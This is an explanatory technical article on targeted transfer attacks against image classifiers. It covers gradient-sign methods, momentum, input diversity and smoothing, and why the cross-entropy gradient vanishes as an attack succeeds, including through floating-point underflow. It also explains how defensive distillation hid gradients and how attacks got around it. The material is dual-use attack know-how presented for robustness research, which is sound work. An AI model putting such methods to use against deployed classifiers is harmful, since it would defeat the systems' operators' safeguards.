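# Why targeted adversarial attacks stall: vanishing gradients, the restoring effect, and the loss functions proposed against them

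## How a targeted adversarial example is computed

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately computed change that causes a machine learning model to misclassify it. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a photograph and output one label from a fixed list. The list usually comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. To a person, the altered photograph looks unchanged or, at most, slightly grainy.

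*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) defines an untargeted adversarial example for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ as a nearby image $x'$ that the classifier $f$ misclassifies, $f(x') \neq y$. A targeted example must be classified as a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, $f(x') = y_t$. This label is the target class, and $y$ is the original class. If the original photograph shows a terrier and the target class is "teapot", an output of "spaniel" is enough for an untargeted attack to succeed but not a targeted one.

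Researchers compute such images mainly to measure robustness, meaning how stable a model's output is under small changes to its input. Dong and colleagues describe attacks as a way to test models before deployment and as a source of more varied training data. A weak attack makes a fragile model look robust. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) points out that several advanced defences failed once researchers ran an existing attack for more iterations.

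Computing the change requires the model's internal parameters, which an outsider often lacks. Attackers commonly compute the image on a substitute model that they can access instead. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a recent review by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), calls this substitute the surrogate model and uses "victim model" for the unknown model that receives the image. An attack transfers when it succeeds on the victim. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest at the NIPS machine learning conference, gives transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

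The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps the change to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each colour channel, and the usual budget is 16, about 6% of that range. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses budgets of at most 16 because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

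The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, the logit $z_j$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

An attack also needs a single number that falls as the image comes closer to the desired output. Most attacks use the cross-entropy loss for the target class, which is minus the logarithm of that class's probability:

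$$J(x, y_t) = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A three-class classifier is enough to show the arithmetic. The table gives invented logits for the terrier photograph before and partway through an attack.

| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit during attack | Probability during attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier (original class) | 5 | 0.867 | 4 | 0.114 |
| Spaniel | 3 | 0.117 | 3 | 0.042 |
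| Teapot (target class) | 1 | 0.016 | 6 | 0.844 |

Before the attack, the loss is $-\log 0.016$, or about 4.14. During the attack, it drops to 0.17. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. The logit margin is therefore the useful quantity. It is the target class's logit minus that of a competing class (any other class that still scores high). The margin over "terrier" rises from −4 to 2.

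### One update of the image

The standard procedure is the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced. In their targeted version they chose as target the class that the model considered least likely, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet tend to end in dull mistakes such as one breed of sled dog for another. With $x_i$ for the image after $i$ updates and $\alpha$ for the step size, the rule is

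$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_i, y_t)) \,\}$$

Each update runs the current image through the surrogate and computes the loss. Backpropagation then gives the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which has one entry for every colour value of every pixel, or about 268,000 entries for an image of 299 by 299 pixels. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose. The sign function reduces every entry to +1, −1 or 0, and the attack subtracts $\alpha$ times this sign from the corresponding pixel value to lower the loss. (An untargeted attack uses the loss for the original class and adds instead, to raise the loss.) Finally, the attack clips each value to keep it between $x - \epsilon$ and $x + \epsilon$ and between 0 and 255.

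Here is the ninth update on four pixel values, with $\epsilon = 16$, $\alpha = 2$ and made-up gradients.

| Original value | Value after 8 updates | Gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 116 | +0.0031 | 114 | 114 |
| 64 | 80 | −0.0002 | 82 | 80 |
| 250 | 254 | −0.0470 | 256 | 255 |
| 3 | 7 | +0.0008 | 5 | 5 |

The second value has reached the limit of its budget and the third the top of the scale. Before clipping, all four moved by exactly 2, although the third gradient is more than 200 times the second. Discarding the magnitudes makes sense because each pixel has its own budget. If the loss were a linear function of the image, the best move would be to push every pixel as far as its budget permits in the favourable direction. An older method, FGSM, does this in a single step of size $\epsilon$. A neural network's loss is far from linear, so the attack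 takes many small steps instead.

Eight steps in one direction take a pixel to the edge of its allowed range. An attack that runs for 300 iterations therefore spends most of them revising earlier changes, which depends on gradients that still carry new information.

### Momentum, diverse inputs and gradient smoothing

I-FGSM rarely fails on its surrogate but is much less reliable on other networks. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the untargeted version fooled its surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images, but VGG-16 on only 36.5% and a vision transformer (a newer type of network) on 7.5%. The usual explanation is that the attack overfits to the surrogate. Its iterations exploit peculiarities that other networks do not share, much as a model can memorise its training data. Three widely used additions to I-FGSM are meant to counter this.

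Momentum (MI) comes from Dong and colleagues. The attack steps along a running total of gradients instead of the newest one alone:

$$g_{i+1} = \mu \cdot g_i + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_i, y_t)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_i, y_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1}) \,\}$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it gives every iteration the same weight, even though the scale of the gradient varies between iterations. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the past the total retains. When $\mu$ is zero, the method is the same as I-FGSM. When $\mu$ is one, the total is a plain sum of all normalised gradients so far, and untargeted transfer peaked at this value in the inventors' tests. Momentum is meant to steady the direction of the steps and to carry the image past small regions where the surrogate is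 wrong and other models are not. In the 2026 benchmark, it raised the untargeted rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%.

Diverse inputs (DI) borrow from data augmentation, the practice of training networks on randomly altered copies of their images. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, compute the gradient on a transformed image:

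$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(T(x_i; p), y_t)) \,\}$$

With probability $p$, the function $T$ resizes the image to a random side length between 299 and 329 pixels and pads it with zeros, at random positions, to 330 by 330. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. The resulting gradients don't favor perturbations that work only at one exact alignment with the surrogate's filters. Xie and colleagues also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred best. In their untargeted tests with a budget of 15, the related Inception-v4 misclassified 14.8% of the images computed on Inception-v3 with plain I-FGSM, 35.5% with DI, 36.6% with momentum and 63.9% with both.

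However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that DI can reduce transfer when the surrogate is a robust model, one trained to withstand perturbations, and that the resizing causes most of the reduction. Most work on targeted transfer uses ordinary surrogates, for which the earlier finding that DI improves transfer still holds.

Gradient smoothing (TI, for "translation-invariant") starts from a similar idea. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image at once, which means optimising a weighted sum of losses, $\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, J(T_{ab}(x), y_t)$, where $T_{ab}$ shifts the image by $a$ and $b$ pixels. With shifts of up to seven pixels each way, that would take 225 gradients per update. But convolutional networks respond almost identically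 to an image and to a slightly shifted copy, so the gradients of the copies are nearly the same gradient, shifted. One gradient then suffices, and the weighted sum becomes a convolution, a local weighted average with a small matrix of weights $W$:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x J(x_i, y_t)) \,\}$$

The weights follow a bell curve, so larger shifts count for less. TI was originally designed to defeat defended models, which tend to rely on different regions of the image than ordinary models do. Adding it to an untargeted attack with diverse inputs and four surrogates raised average success against eight defences from about 62% to 82%. The matrix was originally 15 by 15 for attacks on those defences and 7 by 7 for attacks on ordinary models. Later targeted work used sizes as small as 5 by 5.

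The three additions fit into one update, in which the attack transforms the image, computes the gradient, smooths it, adds it to the running total and steps along the sign of the total. When Zhao and colleagues tested the additions separately, DI produced substantial targeted transfer, while MI and TI each barely improved on the poor baseline. All three together did best. Momentum can steady the direction of the steps but cannot make it more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DI helps because it draws a new transformation at every iteration, which makes the gradients towards the target class more generic.

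### The usual test bed

Most of these experiments use the development set from the 2017 NIPS contest, which contains 1,000 photographs compatible with the ImageNet labels. Each photograph has an assigned target class, so research groups can attack the same images towards the same targets. Zhao and colleagues set the conditions that later papers on targeted transfer largely share: a budget of 16, a step size of 2, 300 iterations, and four networks, each used in turn as surrogate and victim. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers, and Inception-v3 applies filters of several sizes in parallel.

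The targeted success rate is the share of attacked images that the victim model assigns to the target class. It depends heavily on the pair of models. With cross-entropy and all three additions, the rate for images computed on ResNet-50 was 42.6% on DenseNet-121 and 4.1% on Inception-v3. For images computed on VGG-16, it was below 1% on all three other networks. A single average over model pairs can hide most of this variation. The rate also depends on the number of iterations. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it was 26.9% after 20 iterations, a common stopping point in earlier work, and later rose to 42.6%.

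These conditions have changed little since. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026 keeps the 1,000 images, the budget and the 300 iterations for targeted attacks, with a step size of 1.6. It mainly changes the victims, which now include four vision transformers and five defences.

### Why targeted attacks transfer less often

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the victim outputs any of 999 wrong labels, whereas a targeted attack needs one specific label. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that untargeted examples transferred easily, but other models almost never assigned the target class to targeted examples made with existing methods. Using several surrogates at once helped, but targeted examples still transferred much less often. In Dong and colleagues' 2017 momentum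 experiments, untargeted images computed on three networks with a budget of 16 fooled a fourth in 70% to 88% of cases. For targeted images, they tripled the budget to 48 and used six surrogates. The surrogates assigned the target class more than 99% of the time, an ordinary held-out network 11% to 18% of the time, and adversarially trained networks, which learn from adversarial examples, less than 1% of the time.

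Those two experiments differ in their surrogates as well as their goal. Zhao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by scoring the same images both ways on Google's commercial image recognition service. Of 100 images computed with cross-entropy, 51 made the correct label disappear from the service's answers, and 7 made the target class appear.

Success also depends on where the target class ranks for the unmodified photograph. In another of their tests, again with cross-entropy, the targeted success rate was 89.9% when the target was ranked second and 25.1% when it was ranked last.

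*Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, a 2020 conference paper by Li, Deng and colleagues, describes the difference geometrically. An untargeted attack only has to leave the region of the original class, so almost any steady direction will work, whereas a targeted attack has to reach a particular region, which may be in a somewhat different place for the victim model. The paper attributes the poor transfer to two obstacles. First, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the surrogate's probability for the target class nears one, so the late iterations contribute little that is new. Second, the attack optimises only for closeness to the target class, so the finished image can also remain close to its original class, and a victim model may then classify it as that class.

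## Why the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds

The shrinking gradient follows from the definition of cross-entropy and occurs in any classifier that ends in a softmax. The loss for the target class is $J = -z_t + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Suppose one logit $z_i$ rises slightly while the others stay fixed. The logarithm then changes at the rate $e^{z_i} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is the probability $p_i$. The term $-z_t$ changes at the rate −1 if $i$ is the target class and does not change otherwise. Together,

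$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. Li and colleagues build their argument on this formula.

For the target class the entry is $p_t - 1$, which is negative, so raising the target logit lowers the loss. For every other class the entry is $p_i$, which is positive. The probabilities of the other classes add up to $1 - p_t$, so the absolute values of all the entries add up to

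$$\sum_i \left| \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} \right| = (1 - p_t) + \sum_{i \neq t} p_i = 2(1 - p_t)$$

This total is almost 2 when $p_t$ is near 0 and falls to 0 as $p_t$ approaches 1. The table continues the terrier example with a third stage, in which the teapot logit has reached 14 and the other two are still 4 and 3.

| Class | Gradient before (teapot logit 1) | Gradient during attack (teapot logit 6) | Gradient later (teapot logit 14) |
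|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier (original class) | +0.867 | +0.114 | +0.000045 |
| Spaniel | +0.117 | +0.042 | +0.000017 |
| Teapot (target class) | −0.984 | −0.156 | −0.000062 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.968 | 0.312 | 0.000124 |

Between the second stage and the third, the margin over "terrier" grows from 2 to 10 and the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 2,500.

### From the logits back to the pixels

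The attack needs the gradient for the pixels, and the logits are only the last stop before the loss. The final layer computes each logit as $z_i = W_i^\top \phi(x) + b_i$. Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image, $W_i$ is the weight vector for class $i$ and $b_i$ is a constant. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, carry the derivation back one step, to the features:

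$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi} = -\sum_{i \neq t} p_i \,(W_t - W_i)$$

The vector $W_t - W_i$ is the direction in which the target class's margin over class $i$ grows fastest. The attack moves against the gradient, so each competing class $i$ contributes a push along $W_t - W_i$ with weight $p_i$. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore favors larger margins over all competing classes, but each push weakens as the probability of its class approaches zero. Backpropagation through the earlier layers then turns this feature gradient into a pixel gradient.

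A little algebra separates the size of the gradient from its direction:

$$\nabla_x J = -(1 - p_t) \sum_{i \neq t} q_i \, \nabla_x (z_t - z_i), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_t} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}}$$

The factor $1 - p_t$ scales the whole gradient. The shares $q_i$ add up to one and divide the push among the competing classes. They depend only on the differences between the competing classes' logits, not on the target logit. In the terrier example, "terrier" has a share of 73% and "spaniel" 27%, whether the teapot logit is 6 or 14.

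### Strong at the boundary, weak beyond it

With only two classes, the target class's probability depends only on the margin $m$ between the two logits: $p_t = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. The table gives the original class's remaining probability and the size of the logit gradient at several margins. The last column gives the gradient size for an untargeted attack on the same image. That attack raises the loss for the original class, so its gradient has size $2(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the original class's probability.

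| Margin of target over original class | Remaining probability, $1 - p_t$ | Gradient size, targeted | Gradient size, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.9975 | 1.995 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 1.995 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00009 | almost 2 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000004 | almost 2 |

A margin of zero marks the decision boundary, where the model's output switches from one class to the other. The targeted gradient is still at half its maximum there. It vanishes only inside the target class's region, after the attack has succeeded on the surrogate, the model whose gradients it uses. This explains why targeted attacks with cross-entropy work so well on the surrogate. The vanishing gradient is a problem for transfer, because an image just inside the target region on the surrogate may fall outside it on the victim. Weng and colleagues therefore want the margin to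 keep growing throughout the attack, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

In an untargeted attack, the cross-entropy gradient instead starts weak, when the model confidently gives the correct label, and grows as the original class loses probability. Once the attack has crossed the decision boundary, the gradient for going further is almost at full strength. This difference is easy to miss because both attacks use the same loss function, with a different label and the opposite sign.

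The gradient disappears only when the softmax saturates on the target class. If it saturates on the original class, as it often does for an unmodified photograph, a targeted attack gets the largest logit gradient possible. Explanations of the problem sometimes blur this distinction. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), which concerns remote-sensing images, attributes the tiny gradient to one or more extreme logits that saturate the softmax.

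The two-class figures also exaggerate the effect somewhat for ImageNet, because the small probabilities of many other classes add up. If the target class led each of the other 999 classes by exactly 10, their combined probability would be 0.043, compared with 0.000045 in the two-class case. In practice, most classes lie far below the strongest competitors, so the true figure usually falls between the two.

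### Does the size matter if the attack uses only the sign?

However, the factor $1 - p_t$ has no effect on plain I-FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries and moves every pixel by the same amount, $\alpha$. Because $1 - p_t$ is positive and multiplies every entry, it changes none of the signs, and removing it from the formula would leave every step the same.

The objection is correct for I-FGSM in exact arithmetic. Computers round, however, and *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines the resulting errors for each phase of an attack. The objection also applies to gradient smoothing, because a weighted average of gradients shrinks by the same factor as the gradients. Weng and colleagues themselves use this reasoning elsewhere in their paper when they argue that two losses whose gradients differ mainly by a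 constant factor will change the image in much the same way.

The same reasoning weakens a criticism of losses with growing gradients. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the Poincaré loss, which Li and colleagues propose as a replacement for cross-entropy, makes the steps too large, so the attack overshoots the minimum. But a sign step has the same size however large the gradient is, and when Zhao and colleagues varied the step size itself, the targeted success rates hardly changed.

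Cross-entropy's saturation can harm a sign-based attack only by changing the signs of the gradient. Momentum can cause this because it sums gradients from different iterations before taking the sign, so their relative sizes affect the result. The signs could also change because the shares $q_i$, which determine the gradient's direction, can concentrate the push on very few competing classes. This concentration is a separate effect from the shrinkage, but both come from the exponentials in the softmax.

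### Momentum with and without normalisation

Whether shrinkage passes through momentum depends on one division. The original rule by Dong and colleagues divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, which removes the factor $1 - p_t$ completely. A gradient from deep inside the target region then counts as much as one from the start. The algorithm that Li and colleagues print for their own attack leaves the division out:

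$$g_{i+1} = \mu \cdot g_i + \nabla_x J$$

With this version, early gradients are large and late ones small, so the early ones dominate the total. Suppose the gradient halves at every iteration and the decay factor $\mu$ is one, the value that Li and colleagues use. The table shows how much of the total so far comes from the newest gradient.

| Iteration | Newest gradient's share, with division | Newest gradient's share, without division |
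|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.0001% |

Without the division, all the gradients after the tenth iteration add up to no more than the tenth gradient, about a thousandth of the total, so hardly any pixel could still reverse its direction. At the usual step size of 2, a pixel that always moves the same way reaches the edge of its range after 8 steps, and clipping cancels every step after that. Most iterations of a 300-iteration attack would therefore leave the image unchanged.

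Real gradients need not shrink this steadily. With diverse inputs, the surrogate may give one resized copy a much lower target probability than the last one, and the gradient for that copy is then larger. Momentum without the division gives such a copy more weight, which is arguably sensible, since the copy shows where the perturbation does not yet work. The division removes this extra weight. Li and colleagues object to it on similar grounds, because it makes every iteration contribute equally to the total, however small its gradient.

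Even with the division, the newest gradient's share falls to 5% after 20 iterations and 0.3% after 300. This happens because a decay factor of one keeps every earlier gradient at full weight, not because of cross-entropy. With a factor of 0.8, the newest gradient's share would never fall below 20%.

### Noise curing and the evidence for it

Li and colleagues call it noise curing when successive perturbation steps become nearly identical because old momentum outweighs new gradients. In their view, this helps untargeted attacks but hurts targeted ones, because steps that no longer respond to the current gradient can miss the minimum of the loss for the target class. If the direction is slightly wrong in the last iterations, each further step adds to the error.

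They support this with two measurements, each taken over 20 iterations and averaged over the first 10 images of the 1,000-image set. The first is the size of the pixel gradient relative to its size in the first iteration, with six ordinary networks combined as the surrogate. It fell as the attack went on with cross-entropy, but grew mildly with the Poincaré loss. The second is the cosine similarity of successive perturbations, which is 1 when two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was very high in the last few iterations with cross-entropy and momentum, and lower with the Poincaré loss.

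Ten images are a small sample, 1% of the set, and one unusual photograph can visibly shift their average. Li and colleagues chose the first ten to avoid picking favourable cases, but this does not make the average more precise.

The attack may also have been too short to show much vanishing. The similarity chart also plots the target class's probability, on an axis that ends at 0.70. If the average probability stayed below that value, the average size of the logit gradient was still at least 0.6, which is about 30% of its maximum and far larger than the table's values for margins of 10 or 20.

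Nor does high similarity require a shrinking gradient. Take an extreme case in which all the gradients have the same length and each one is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so that no two iterations agree on anything. With a decay factor of one, the cosine similarity between the running total after $n$ iterations and the next total is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}}$$

This similarity between successive totals is 0.71 after the first iteration, 0.95 after the tenth and 0.97 after the nineteenth. (The signs of the totals, which the attack applies to the image, would agree somewhat less.) Accumulating gradients over many iterations is enough to make successive steps alike. Li and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the similarity is high even though the momentum rule rescales the gradients, and attributing it to accumulation. But rescaling removes the shrinkage, so the shrinkage cannot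 cause the high similarity in that case.

The comparison with the Poincaré loss has a related weakness. The paper's formula for the standard momentum attack normalises the gradient, but the formula for its own attack does not. If the experiments followed these formulas, the two similarity curves come from attacks that differ in both loss and normalisation. Without normalisation, growing gradients give the newest iteration extra weight, which would lower the similarity by itself. Isolating the effect of the loss would require running both losses under the same momentum rule.

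It is also unclear how much similar steps harm such a short attack. The step size was the budget divided by the number of iterations, or 0.8. A pixel therefore uses its full budget of 16 only if all 20 steps go the same way, and a single reversal leaves it at 14.4. The 300-iteration attacks in later work have far more chances to change direction, so a frozen direction would harm them more.

Zhao and colleagues measured the decline of the loss itself on a larger sample. Averaged over 100 randomly selected images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the cross-entropy loss quickly approached zero. Near $p_t = 1$, the loss $-\log p_t$ is almost equal to $1 - p_t$, so a loss close to zero implies a logit gradient close to zero. This is good evidence that saturation occurs on an ordinary surrogate, but it does not show that momentum is the reason saturation leads to poor transfer.

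### A push against only the strongest competitors

The direction of the gradient can go wrong even if its size has no effect. In the feature space, the direction in which cross-entropy moves the image is

$$W_t - \sum_{i \neq t} q_i W_i$$

that is, towards the target class's weight vector and away from a weighted average of the others. The weights $q_i$ fall off exponentially. A class whose logit is 1 below that of the strongest competitor gets 37% as much weight as that competitor, a class 3 below gets 5%, and a class 5 below gets 0.7%. If one competitor leads the remaining 998 classes by 10, those 998 together receive about 4% of the push. The attack then does little more than separate the target class from a single rival.

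Pushing down the strongest competing class lowers the surrogate's loss efficiently, but the perturbation may transfer badly if the victim's strongest competitor is a different class. A perturbation that mainly separates "teapot" from "terrier" on the surrogate may do little to separate "teapot" from "pitcher", which may be the class the victim outputs. The strongest competitor can also change between iterations, as the attack pushes one class down and another takes its place, so that successive gradients partly cancel. Both effects are plausible consequences of the formula, but their size can't be determined from it alone.

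Weng and colleagues doubled all the logits before the softmax, which squares the ratio between any two competitors' shares and so concentrates the push further. After 300 iterations, the targeted success rate fell from 42.7% to 19.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and from 10.9% to 3.2% from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16. These results are averages over five runs on the full set of 1,000 images, so they are much more reliable than the measurements of noise curing.

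However, doubling the logits also doubles every margin in the softmax's input, so the gradient shrinks earlier. In an attack without momentum, the sign step would cancel that shrinkage, and the drop in transfer would have to come from the gradient's changed direction or from rounding. The experiment used momentum, so its results don't show which of these caused the drop. They do show that a sharper softmax hurts transfer considerably, even though every step still moves each pixel by at most the same fixed amount. Dividing the logits has the opposite effect, and one of the remedies is based on it.

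### The logit margin stops growing

Saturation is most directly visible in the logits. Weng and colleagues attacked 50 randomly chosen images on ResNet-50 and recorded the three highest logits, one for the target class and two for competing classes. They also recorded the target class's average margin over the 20 strongest competitors.

With cross-entropy, all three logits and the margin rose quickly in the first few iterations. The margin then levelled off near 10 and stayed roughly there as the logits fell together. At a margin of 10 over each of 20 competitors, the remaining probability is about 0.0009 (ignoring the weaker classes), and the logit gradient is about a thousandth of its initial size.

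Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so the joint decline does not raise the loss, and nothing in the loss keeps the target logit high. Once the margin is large enough, the target logit can drift downwards for hundreds of iterations without visibly changing the loss. An attacker who watches only the surrogate's confidence would see a value close to 100% throughout and miss the decline.

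Transfer also slowed, though later than the margin did. Weng and colleagues measured a success rate from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 of 17.4% after 20 iterations, 27.6% after 100 and 29.1% after 300. The gain of only 1.5 percentage points over the last 200 iterations fits the idea that transfer stalls when the margin stalls. The 10-point gain between iterations 20 and 100 fits less well, because if the margin had already levelled off within the first few iterations, something else must have kept improving the image. Diverse inputs are a likely cause, since each new resizing can correct a perturbation that works only at certain scales, even if the average margin stays the same.

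The plateau is also puzzling because these attacks take sign steps, so a small gradient should not by itself stop the margin from growing while the budget still leaves room. Possible explanations include concentration on a few competitors, rounding when gradients become this small, and momentum computed without the division. The last explanation applies only if the code omits the division. Zhao and colleagues include it in their published momentum rule, and Weng and colleagues built their experiments on the code that Zhao's group released, but that code may not match the published formula.

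### Gradient size as a predictor of transfer

If vanishing gradients were the main cause of poor transfer, attacks with larger gradients should transfer better. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *S4ST* with 12 existing attack methods, most based on image transformations, in 40 configurations. They kept the loss the same, ran 900 iterations on each of 1,000 images and compared the average gradient length with the rise in the target class's probability on the victim models.

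Within a single method, configurations with larger gradients often transferred better, but the correlation across methods was weak, so gradient size is a poor predictor of which transformation will transfer better.

The result is a limited test of the vanishing-gradient explanation because Liu and colleagues varied the transformations, not the loss. Their momentum rule also includes the division, so larger gradients could not have helped simply by outweighing older ones. Within a method, larger gradients more likely accompany better transfer without causing it, because stronger transformations keep the surrogate less confident, which enlarges the gradient, and also prevent overfitting, which improves transfer.

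Their baseline combined momentum and gradient smoothing with a version of cross-entropy that rescales the logits to prevent saturation, but it did not transform the image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its targeted success rate averaged 0.8% over 14 victim models. Adding diverse inputs while keeping the same loss raised the average to 22.4%.

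## When the gradient is lost to floating-point arithmetic

The cross-entropy gradient shrinks but never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, though it can on a computer. Most neural networks run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits and introduces two kinds of error. Underflow turns a number into zero when it is too close to zero for the format to hold, which happens below about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. Rounding replaces a number with the nearest one available, so $1 + 0.000000002$ becomes exactly 1.

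Both errors affect the softmax. Software usually subtracts the largest logit from all the logits first, which prevents overflow and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the target class leads a single competing class by a margin $m$, the computer therefore computes $p_t = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. In exact arithmetic, the gradient entries for the two classes have equal size and opposite sign. The table shows their values in 32-bit arithmetic.

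| Margin | Exact size of both entries | Computed entry, target class | Computed entry, competing class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.540 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.542 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.540 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 15 | 3.06 × 10⁻⁷ | −3.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.06 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

At a margin of 15, the target's entry is 17% too large, because $1 + e^{-15}$ has to be rounded to a number the format can hold. Above a margin of about 16.6, the sum rounds to 1, so the computed $p_t$ is exactly 1 and the entry $p_t - 1$ is zero. The competing class's entry is still correct, since floating point stores small numbers with the same relative precision as large ones. The gradient then pushes the competing class down without pushing the target class up, and taking the sign cannot correct this change in direction.

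In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{-m}$ underflows as well above a margin of about 103, and the whole gradient is zero. I-FGSM then leaves every pixel unchanged. Normalised momentum doesn't help, because it would divide zero by zero. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put the underflow threshold at 16.64 for 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 for 32-bit and 744.44 for 64-bit.

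A targeted attack reaches these margins only after it has succeeded, but an untargeted attack can start there if the original class has a large enough lead.

### How defensive distillation hid the gradient

A defence based on distillation produced such leads through its training method. Distillation trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network outputs. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used two networks of the same size and divided the logits by a large constant, the temperature, while training them. After training, they set the temperature back to 1. The success rate of attacks fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Papernot and colleagues attributed the gain to smoother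 models, whose gradients were smaller by a factor of up to $10^{30}$.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, traced the small gradients to the size of the logits. A network trained at temperature 100, which divides its logits by 100, learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. With the temperature back at 1, the distilled network's softmax output is so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient usually rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which use the logits directly, still found an adversarial example for every image they tried. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes the defence as an example of gradient masking, which hides the gradient attackers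 need.

Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argued that a sophisticated attack had not been needed to break the defence. Distillation saturates the softmax on the original class, which weakens the gradient only for untargeted attacks. In their experiments on two MNIST digits, with a temperature of 30, distillation stopped untargeted FGSM and I-FGSM but not the targeted versions.

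JSMA is an apparent exception, a targeted attack that distillation does stop. It changes pixels in pairs, one to raise the target class's probability and one to lower the original class's. Katzir and Elovici point out that the second change depends on the gradient that distillation removes.

Carlini and Wagner, however, reported that targeted FGSM also failed on distilled networks, because the gradients were almost always zero. The cause may be how the code computed the loss. If a program computes the softmax and then takes its logarithm in a separate step, a tiny target probability underflows to zero and the gradient is lost. Computing both in one step avoids this and correctly gives −1 for the target class's entry in the gradient. But underflow doesn't explain why FGSM still failed when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature, and they could not explain it either.

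### Two losses that use the logits directly

The Carlini-Wagner loss leaves out the softmax. In its targeted form it is

$$f(x') = \max\left( \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa \right)$$

where $\kappa$ is the margin at which the attack may stop. Until the target class leads by $\kappa$, the gradient has an entry of −1 for the target class, +1 for the strongest competing class and 0 for all others. There are no exponentials, so the entries stay the same size as the margin grows. Beyond $\kappa$ the loss is constant and its gradient is zero, but the attacker chooses that point. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to zero when they wanted the smallest possible change to the image. An attack meant to transfer needs a larger value.

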